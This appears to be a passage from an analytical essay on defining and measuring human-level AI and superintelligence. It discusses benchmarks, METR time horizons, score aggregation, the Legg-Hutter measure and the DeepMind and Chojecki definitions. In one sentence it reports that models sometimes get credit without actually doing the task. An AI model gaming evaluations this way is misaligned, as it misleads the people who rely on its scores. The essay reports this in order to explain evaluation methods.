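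Another objection is that humans are not general, so matching them could not make a machine general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that evolution fitted us for a narrow range of tasks and that we can't see our own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever. It is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better than Carlsen, so he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

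Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They think a brain is general in the same sense as a computer, in that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time and memory, and that within real limits humans can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. They seem to be right about that, but their objection applies to the word "general" in AGI and hardly affects the term "human-level". Someone who wants to know whether S will replace analysts, or whether its supervisors can follow what it does, is asking about human abilities, even if those cover only a small part of all possible tasks.

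Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and can also fill in skills that we lack. Like the terms it is supposed to replace, this definition leaves open which humans to exceed and what is important, but it adds the ability to learn. S fails 20 office tasks. If it could master each of them in an afternoon, a definition that counts only what a system can do today would understate its abilities.

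## Measuring whether a system is human-level

Even when a definition of "human-level" specifies the humans, tasks and costs, an examiner still has to turn it into a test. This means choosing particular tasks, measuring how well people do them, scoring S's attempts, combining the scores and comparing the result with a threshold. An error or debatable choice at any step can change the conclusion.

### Tasks, baselines and scores

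Tasks that a program can mark are not a fair sample of work, though examiners like them because the marking is consistent and takes little effort. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A test of checkable tasks therefore covers the work that models have practised most. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, included some tasks that call for judgement in its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring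 philosophical arguments.

The baseline is how humans perform on the same tasks, and a weak baseline inflates the system's score. If the people who set the baseline in mathematics work at half the speed of a median professional, S's score will be twice what it should be. A baseline also covers only what someone chose to measure. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize reports that Astra beat the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That baseline measures efficiency in actions, so the parity doesn't extend to the cost of computing.

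An AI system's score depends on how its work is marked. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents perform substantially worse when their work is marked as a whole rather than by an automatic check. Models also sometimes get credit without doing the task, so METR uses software to flag suspicious attempts and has several people review them.

A model may also have seen the test, or something close to it, in training. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) recommends rephrasing the questions or substituting similar ones. OpenAI substituted similar problems in ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On the original version, Astra scored 100 percent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 percent. On a version built from flaws of the previous three months, they scored 39.0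 and 5.5 percent. The newer flaws may be harder, so we can't attribute the whole drop to memorization, but someone who saw only the original scores would have thought the task was solved.

Tests also stop being useful for ranking the best models once those models get nearly everything right, as Astra does on FrontierMath. Examiners then have to write harder tasks, which makes it more difficult to find people who can set a human baseline.

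### Combining S's scores

Suppose the examiner tests S on five kinds of work and divides each result by that of the median professional in the field, so that a score of 1 means equal to that professional. The scores, which are illustrative, make up S's capability profile:

| Coding | Mathematics | Writing | Long projects | Learning on the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

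Whether S is human-level now depends on how the examiner combines them.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Human-level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.3 / 5 | 1.06 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | (1.5 × 1.8 × 1.1 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/5) | 0.88 | No |
| Minimum | Lowest score | 0.3 | No |
| Count | Scores of at least 1 | 3 of 5 | Yes if a majority is enough, no if the rule requires 90 percent |

The mean lets a surplus in one field make up for a shortfall in another. That suits an employer who has equal amounts of separate work in all five fields and cares about total output. It is misleading when one worker has to do everything. If S's score in mathematics rose to 3.3, its mean would rise to 1.36, but S would be as bad at learning on the job as before.

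The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the scores, and it rewards balance. Adding 0.3 to S's learning score would raise its geometric mean to 1.01, which is enough to pass, while adding 0.3 to its mathematics score would raise it only to 0.91. This suits someone tracking progress towards general ability, or judging a system for projects in which poor work at one stage spoils the others. If the examiner finds a stronger baseline for mathematics, the order of systems can change under the ordinary mean but not under the geometric mean, because every system's geometric mean falls by the same proportion.

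The minimum is suitable for judging whether S can replace a person who works alone and has to do all five things. Definitions that require a machine to be at least as good as a human at everything also rely on the minimum. But a single badly designed test can decide the result.

Counting the tasks on which a system reaches human level suits claims about breadth, such as the "most cognitive tasks" of Morris and colleagues. Like any measure based on a threshold, it ignores how far each score is from the threshold. If S's score for coding rose from 1.5 to 15, the count would stay the same, but if its score for writing slipped from 1.1 to 0.9, S would no longer reach human level on most tasks.

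None of these rules is right for early warning of a particular danger. If a certain kind of cyberattack needs only coding and mathematics, the relevant figure is the lower of S's scores in those two areas, 1.5, and its poor record at learning on the job doesn't matter. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore define "cyberwarfare AI" and "pandemic AI" separately from AGI.

The ordinary mean also requires an interval scale, on which an extra unit always represents the same improvement, as an extra degree Celsius always represents the same rise in temperature. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no such scale. If S's scores only rank performances, we could equally use their square roots. The order stays the same, and 1 is still 1, but S's mean falls from 1.06 to 0.99, so S no longer counts as human-level. The verdicts under the other three rules don't change. Anyone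 who relies on a mean should therefore specify the unit, for example the amount of acceptable work done in an hour.

A result this close to the threshold also needs a margin for error. Suppose each of the five scores has an independent standard error of 10 percent. The standard error of the mean is then about 0.05, and S's true mean has roughly a one-in-eight chance of being below 1. S would pass a rule that uses only the best estimate but fail one that requires 95 percent confidence that the mean is above 1.

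### The ten-domain test

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They base their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and the test scores ten of them out of 10 points each.

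| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The test is a set of task descriptions with examples. One example for storing memories is to ask the model to recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day. Graders choose the best available way of testing each ability, so the test is harder to train for than a fixed list of questions and should stay useful for longer, but two graders may arrive at different totals. The human standard is higher than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 points represents someone who has mastered everything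 in the test, which is more than having a college degree, so presumably many well-educated adults would fall short.

GPT-5's profile is much more uneven than S's. Its mean is 57 percent, but its minimum and geometric mean are zero because it can't store long-term memories. It has full marks in only two of the ten abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a mean lets exceptional performance in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a system with a total of 90 and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

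Replacing the mean with the geometric mean would make the result depend mostly on how strictly the grader marked the weakest ability. If GPT-5 earned one point instead of none for storing memories, its total would rise from 57 to 58, but its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 49 percent.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that the equal weights are also a choice. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics made up 60 percent of the total instead of 30, GPT-5 would score 74. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, a follow-up to the test, describes GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI". That is a fair description of the points, but if Lewis is right, we can infer little from it about how much work remains, because the missing points could be far harder or far easier to gain than the first 57.

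Deciding what counts as having an ability is harder, because a model can use a strength to make up for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion". A model may take in a whole codebase at once because it can't remember the code from one day to the next, or search a database because it can't reliably recall facts. They think these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality.

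The published totals are for models released at least a year before Astra. OpenAI has since added a workaround of this kind to its coding tool Codex, where Astra can keep notes when its working space fills up and search its earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably not count this as memory, since they have in mind something like a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights. But an employer who just wants last week's instructions followed may not care where the model keeps them. The examiner who gave S a score of 0.3 for learning on the job therefore has to specify whether S was allowed to take notes.

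### Time horizons

METR measures tasks on a single scale, the time they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The horizon reflects how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them, and the model usually works several times faster than a person.

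METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It generally takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. The model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success to the length of the task. For a task of length *t*, we can write such a curve as

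*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50 percent time horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose that for S, *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1. On an 8-hour task, *t*/*h* is 1 and the probability of success is one half. On a 2-hour task it is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 percent, so S's 80 percent horizon is 2 hours. The same curve puts S's 99 percent horizon at 8/99 of an hour, or about five minutes. A company that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred would have to check anything longer than that. (METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.)

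"Half the time" is also an average over different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the second figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that to estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest METR had. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

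The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, as METR's November update did. But Cotra points out that the human times for long tasks are more often estimated than measured. Changing the tasks also changes what the horizon measures. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, it acknowledged a slight change in the quantity it was estimating. By Bridgman's rule, the old and new horizons can share a name only as long as they agree for models that both sets of tasks can measure.

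METR's human baselines leave out failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for them raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the professionals it timed are new to the project. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

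The doubling time is much more reliable, and changed by less than 10 percent in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor also multiplies every model's horizon by that factor, so it doesn't change the doubling time. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

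The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This supports Lewis's doubts about scales, since a steady doubling of the horizon need not reflect a steady improvement in ability.

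The largest discrepancy is between METR's tasks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. For September 2026, Naam puts the best model's 80 percent horizon at 26.7 hours on tasks like METR's. The companies' data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of this gap comes from comparing different models, but with the models matched, the METR-style figures are still 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

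The comparison has weaknesses. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from scores on other benchmarks, and critics have told Naam that those scores may be the wrong basis and have raised the issue of real tasks that are impossible. Even so, METR's own account would lead us to expect a gap in this direction. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals, and METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart to suggest that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading, saying that even an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs.

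No particular time horizon amounts to human level. An examiner could choose a threshold, such as an 80 percent success rate on tasks that take a person a working week, but would still need to know how often people succeed at those tasks. If half of the professionals who attempt a 20-hour task fail, a model that succeeds half the time has matched them on that task, and requiring 80 percent would hold it to a higher standard than they meet.

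### Has human-level AI arrived?

The two measures can't settle whether AGI, or human-level AI in a broad sense, already exists, and in 2026 well-informed people gave opposite answers. OpenAI spoke of "the AGI era" when it released Astra, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived earlier. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. In 2023, he and Peter Norvig had announced that AGI was here, on the grounds that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

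Goertzel and Joscha Bach, another pioneer of the field, say AGI has not arrived. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, or use so much computing power to answer the simplest question. Goertzel has used Astra and says it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and lacks a creative spark.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) also put AGI in the future, calling it "a concrete next-decade target" for many AI organisations. In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) see the first signs of AGI in current systems but think these systems still lack fundamental capabilities.

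Much of this disagreement is about the word "AGI". If we stop using it, as Chalmers suggests, Agüera y Arcas and Bach can agree that language models handle an open-ended range of requests and that they needed an enormous amount of text to learn how. They differ on whether to judge a system by that range, as Agüera y Arcas does, or by how efficiently it learns, as Bach does. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge what current models can do, citing a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, but they still describe AGI as something to come.

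Mossakowski and Grass use a much stricter standard. They define AGI as a system that reaches the level of 99 percent of human experts across a wide range of non-physical tasks and can work alone on tasks that take "hours, days, or weeks", or longer. A model with a 12-hour horizon meets the second condition only if hours are enough, so even this definition can't be applied until someone decides how long the tasks must be.

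Aguilera Briones argues that more evidence about what systems can do won't by itself end the argument. That seems right about which definition to choose, but evidence can still change whether a system counts as human-level under any one definition, and the evidence has been changing quickly. Aguilera Briones measured efficiency in learning new skills by citing the 2025 ARC competition, where the best entry solved 24 percent of a hidden set of problems that people find easy. Astra has since scored 95 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Bach could reply that Astra needed far more training than a person does before it could learn so efficiently, but a critic who relied on the low ARC scores now needs a different argument.

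Some of the disagreement is about facts, as with Goertzel's remark about a creative spark. He was talking about his own work with Astra, and may be right about that. As a claim about what Astra can do in general, the remark is hard to defend unless "creative" excludes new mathematics. Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart (the best previous result was 240), and it improved part of a result about large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years.

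People also disagree about how much success on checkable tasks will carry over to work that is harder to judge. METR's results on designing evaluations and the short horizons in the companies' own data suggest that it has carried over only partly so far. People who expect the gap between the two kinds of work to close soon and people who expect it to last will make different predictions about S's 0.6 on long projects, however they define "human-level".

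## Distinguishing superintelligence from human-level AI

A human-level system matches people, while a superintelligent one far exceeds them. A definition of superintelligence therefore has to specify whom the system must exceed, at which tasks, and by how much. Because AI abilities develop unevenly, even the first human-level system will be well ahead of people at many tasks, so beating humans at some tasks can't be enough to make a system superintelligent.

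### Good's machine and Bostrom's three forms

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". By this definition, the machine must be far better at every intellectual activity than the cleverest person at that activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good expected the result to be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good also thought that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early, and declined to guess what principles its successors would use.

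Part of this argument is true by definition, since a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity surpasses everyone at designing machines. But Good compared the machine with individuals, and large teams build modern AI systems. For example, a company of 2,000 engineers might make its systems 40 percent better each year, while its best engineer working alone would manage 1 percent and the machine 5 percent. The machine would far surpass any one engineer but still make progress much more slowly than the company that built it. An intelligence explosion would therefore require many copies of the machine, or a machine that surpasses whole organizations and not just individuals. It would also require that the improvements not dwindle from one generation to the next, which Good's definition doesn't guarantee.

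Bostrom's 2014 definition describes a superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance is much better than that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" allows exceptions, so a superintelligence could be no better than humans in a few domains. "Humans" is vaguer than "any man however clever", the comparison in I. J. Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine, and an "intellect" need not be a machine.

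Bostrom also described three forms that superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to *Speed superintelligence*, a glossary entry on the discussion site EA Forum. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes many smaller intellects that together do vastly better than "any current cognitive system" in a wide range of very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, explains that a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, while a collective one is especially good at tasks that divide into parts.

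To see how the forms differ, suppose a project takes 10,000 hours of work, of which 2,000 must be done in sequence. A single mind running at 100 times human speed finishes in 100 hours. A hundred minds at ordinary speed can share only the other 8,000 hours, so they need 2,000 + 80 = 2,080 hours. If the project also depends on an idea that no human could have, both may fail to finish it, and only a quality superintelligence can.

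| Definition | Comparison class | Margin | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | The cleverest person at each activity | Far | All intellectual activities |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Humans, not further specified | Great | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Speed form | A typical human mind | Much faster, but not otherwise better | Whatever a typical mind can do |
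| Collective form | Any current cognitive system | Vast | Many very general domains |
| Quality form | A typical human mind | Qualitatively much more intelligent | Not specified |

The speed form may not meet Good's definition. A typical mind running 10,000 times faster does 27 years of thinking in a day, which compensates for much of its lack of exceptional ability. But if there are theorems that a typical person would not prove in any number of years, this mind doesn't far surpass the cleverest mathematician. The collective form has the most demanding comparison class, since "any current cognitive system" presumably includes companies and scientific communities, which are themselves groups of minds working together.

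### The Legg-Hutter score

Words such as "far" and "greatly" suggest that there is a scale on which to measure the distance. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who later helped to write *From AGI to ASI*, proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They compared definitions of intelligence by psychologists and took from them a common core, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned this into a formula:

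Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The rewards define the goal. An environment for chess, for example, pays the agent for winning.
- Σ tells us to add up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can never exceed 1.
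- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the four numbers, but it gives 58 as the next, which we would not consider the intelligent answer.

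Suppose there were only three environments. The first rewards an agent for never repeating its last action. The second is a playground slide, where resting earns a little now and climbing earns nothing now but more next turn. The third is chess. The complexities and rewards below are made up, and real environments would have much longer descriptions.

| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program | Simple learner | Planner |
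|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Slide | 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 10 | 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Score Υ** | | | **0.001** | **0.075** | **0.141** |

The planner's score is 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.031 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.3, or about 0.141. The chess program plays perfectly but has by far the lowest score, because chess is complex and the program can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter reach the same conclusion about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer.

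The score places every agent on a continuum, from one that acts at random up to a theoretical maximum, and the formula marks no point where human level ends and superintelligence begins. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the maximum score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives each a probability based on its simplicity and the evidence so far, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Other agents may do better in some environments, but none has a higher weighted average across all of them.

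Nobody can compute the score exactly, because finding K(μ) requires knowing which short programs reproduce the environment. Some programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of those, so we can find a short description but can't in general be sure that there isn't a shorter one. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops a practical substitute. The basic approach is to generate environments at random, test the agent in a finite number of them and combine the results.

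Legg and Hutter don't regard this as a defect in the definition, and they compare it to randomness. A random sequence has no regularity at all, and nobody can check for every regularity. But if we defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. They think we should define the concept as well as we can and then look for better tests. That is reasonable for a theorist, but a regulator still has to use one of the tests.

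A more serious objection to the weights is that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference computer, so a different computer can change the order of the agents. Suppose ours had chess built in, so that describing chess took 2 bits, while the alternating game took 7 and the slide 9. The chess program would then score 0.25 and the planner 0.084. Legg and Hutter acknowledge the problem but expect the choice between simple reference computers to matter little for highly intelligent agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with performance in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the formula.

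We also can't use the score to measure how far a system is from human level, because nobody knows what a human would score. Legg and Hutter suspect that a human's score might not be very high compared with those of some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses. Defining superintelligence as exceeding humans therefore still requires comparing systems with people at tasks that people care about.

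### Google DeepMind's definition

In *From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind published in June 2026, Genewein and colleagues place AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI) on a continuum, an idea they take from the Legg-Hutter score. They conclude that they don't need an exact threshold as long as the two are far apart. They place AGI at roughly the level of the median individual on most cognitive tasks, the same as "Competent AGI" in the grid of Morris and colleagues. They define superintelligence as exceeding large groups of human experts in virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The end point of the continuum is AIXI, which real systems can approach but never reach.

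They make the middle level more concrete by setting a minimum. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010. It must also work faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more". The group is about as large as a specialised research field or a big corporation. The standard is the best result the group could achieve, even if it would come from one brilliant member.

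Under this definition, a superintelligence must surpass within one year what 30,000 experts could accomplish in ten. The experts' work comes to 300,000 expert-years, or 600 million hours at 2,000 working hours a year. If a later version of S did every task as well as an expert and ran day and night, each copy would work 8,760 hours a year, and about 68,000 copies at human speed could supply the hours. But if one chain of steps in the project occupied the experts for the whole ten years, or 20,000 working hours, a copy at human speed would need 2.3 years to finish it. Finishing within a year would then take 30,000 copies that each worked at least 2.3 times as fast as an expert and coordinated just as well. Even then, they would only equal the experts' result, and the definition requires them to surpass it.

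The definition does not limit what a system may cost to run. At S's illustrative price of 400 dollars for an hour's worth of work, the project would cost 240 billion dollars. If the price fell fourfold each year, a rate that Genewein and colleagues treat as a conservative estimate for running a fixed AI workload, the project would cost about 230 million dollars after five years. The system would count as a superintelligence throughout, although almost nobody could afford to use it at full scale at first and many companies could five years later.

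The speed requirement is hard to apply to projects that depend on physical processes. Genewein and colleagues point out that the physical world runs in real time, so a superintelligence can't speed up an experiment it can't simulate. If the experts' project includes watching patients for five years, a superintelligence can't finish it in one. Either such projects fall under the exceptions that "virtually all" allows, or the factor of ten should apply only to the thinking. The second reading seems better, because medicine is too large a field to treat as an exception.

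A system that far exceeds human experts would still be subject to the speed of light, shortages of energy and materials, and mathematical limits on what any computer can work out. We can't infer from the definition that a superintelligence could, for example, stop people ageing.

#### Why 2010?

A fixed date, as in the survey that specified workers of 2019, keeps the standard from rising as people's tools improve. Without one, the experts could in the extreme case build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so no system could ever outperform them. Fixing the technology and allowing only ten years prevents this. The choice of date has some historical support, since the world's AI researchers had the ten years from 2010 and did not produce a superintelligence.

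The fixed date makes the comparison impossible to run, because we can't put 30,000 experts back in 2010. An examiner would have to estimate what they would have achieved, perhaps from the record of large projects at the time. Two examiners could easily disagree about a system that was only slightly better than such a group. This matters less for the report's own purpose, which is to discuss the routes from AGI to something far beyond it.

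#### The "human obsolescence" alternative

Genewein and colleagues also considered defining superintelligence as a system that performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. Suppose that on some general scale a large group of experts scores 60, the system scores 90, and the two together score 95. The system far outscores the experts but does not meet the definition, because their help still adds 5 points.

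They rejected this definition for two reasons. First, it sets a higher bar, possibly a much higher one if people working with AI can keep contributing long after the AI has surpassed them. Second, it wrongly suggests that humans would be obsolete once they had no intellectual work to add, although humans would still be needed to use the system for results that humans find useful and worthwhile. The second problem concerns how readers will interpret the word, and a different name could solve it. The first is more important, because a definition that a system meets only long after it has overtaken every human organisation would be of little use to anyone preparing for that event.

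### Statistical margins over expert teams

A definition can instead specify the margin statistically, which makes it possible to run a test. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, ranks systems from AAI-0, for software that follows a fixed script, to AAI-5, for superintelligence. The name refers to Nikolai Kardashev's scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. AAI-4, or "full AGI", requires parity with human professionals in every family of tasks. For AAI-5, the system has to beat teams of experts working under the same constraints, and its margin in each family is

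*m* = (*q*_A − *q*_H) / σ

where *q*_A is the average quality of the system's work, *q*_H is the average quality of the experts' work, and σ is the standard error of the difference. Chojecki suggests requiring *m* to be at least 2, which corresponds to the usual 95 percent standard of statistical significance.

Suppose the system averages 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, the experts average 0.80, and the difference varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of the average difference is 0.10 divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

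| Tasks in the family | Standard error | *m* | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.020 | 1 | No |
| 100 | 0.010 | 2 | Yes, just |
| 400 | 0.005 | 4 | Yes, easily |

The system is equally good in all three rows, but our certainty that it is better than the experts changes, and *m* measures this certainty, not the size of the lead. With enough tasks, a system only slightly better than expert teams would pass, even though it did not *far* exceed them. An examiner can repair the rule by also requiring a minimum lead, for example 95 percent confidence that the system is at least 0.15 ahead. This still needs a quality scale on which the experts score well below the maximum. If they already score 0.95 out of 1, no system can be 0.15 ahead of them.

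One of the further conditions for AAI-5 is a large rise in the system's overall score above the level at which it reached AAI-4. Others are high scores for coordination and for output per dollar, a steady supply of successful innovations, and self-improvement that holds steady or speeds up in 80 percent of the families. These conditions make AAI-5 a much narrower concept than Good's. A system that could solve any problem better than any human organisation would not be superintelligent on this scale if its makers had prevented it from modifying itself. The definition is therefore poorly suited to analysing how such a system could be misused.

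Chojecki also proves that a system at AAI-3, or "baby AGI", will reach AAI-5 using finite resources, and describes this as formalising the intuition that superintelligence is then a matter of time. The theorem assumes, among other things, that whenever the system's lead over the experts in some family is too small, the lead grows at no less than some fixed positive rate. A lead that keeps growing at such a rate will reach any finite target. Chojecki says that the result depends on the conditions, but it fails the smuggling test as an argument that superintelligence is coming, because people disagree about whether the lead would keep growing.

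### Systems that match every expert

Suppose a later version of S did each of its 100 tasks exactly as well as the best specialist in that task. No person is the best at more than a few things. A specialist who was the best at only 3 of the tasks would match S on those and do worse than S on the other 97. S would therefore be far more capable overall than any individual, even though it did no task better than the best specialist.

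S doesn't meet Good's definition, because it doesn't far surpass the best tax lawyer at tax law. It doesn't meet AAI-5 either, because a tie gives a margin of zero. It may or may not meet Bostrom's definition, depending on whether "humans" means each person or the best person in each domain. Genewein and colleagues think that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, and they place it between their AGI and their ASI without naming it.

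An intermediate category seems right, and it should have its own label, such as "expert-level at everything". AI systems may not stay in that category for long, because digital systems have advantages that grow with computing power. Their owners can run them faster, copy them with everything they have learned, and let the copies share experience directly. A company that owned one such system could run thousands of copies, and the group might outperform human organisations even if no single copy was better than an expert. That would depend on how well the copies worked together, which Genewein and colleagues describe as poorly understood.

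### Is there one quantity to exceed?

Some critics say that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so it makes no sense to speak of far more of it. The dispute is older than AI. The psychologist Louis Thurstone identified seven primary mental abilities, and Howard Gardner argued that musical, spatial, interpersonal and other abilities are separate intelligences. Charles Spearman held that a general factor, *g*, explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Many psychologists now combine the two views in a hierarchy, with *g* at the top and specialised abilities below it. But *g* comes from correlations among human scores, and an AI system need not show the same pattern. A chess program, for example, can excel at chess and lack other abilities.

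The objection counts against ranking humans and machines on a single scale, but superintelligence can be defined without one. A system that is better than people at every skill scores higher however we weight the skills, so we don't have to decide whether intelligence is one ability or several. Good's definition has this form. Bostrom's "virtually all" weakens it a little, because weights begin to matter once there are exceptions. Suppose people score 100 on each of ten skills and a system scores 300 on nine of them and 50 on the tenth. Its weighted average falls below 100 only if the tenth skill has more than 80 percent of the weight. If the system scored 120 on the nine, that threshold would drop to about 29 percent. A large margin therefore makes the result much less sensitive to the weights, which is why people who can't agree on whether a system is human-level might well agree later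 that it is superintelligent.

This reply doesn't fully explain "far", since "three times as good" means little for skills that have no natural unit. Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by expressing the margin in people and years, which anyone can count without first defining intelligence.

Drexler (2019) raises a different objection in *Reframing Superintelligence*, that the standard definitions conflate the ability to learn with the ability to perform tasks. We call a child intelligent for learning well, and an expert intelligent for what they can do. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories could still solve hard problems, and we would still call that person intelligent. The two abilities are closely connected in humans, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that works without learning.

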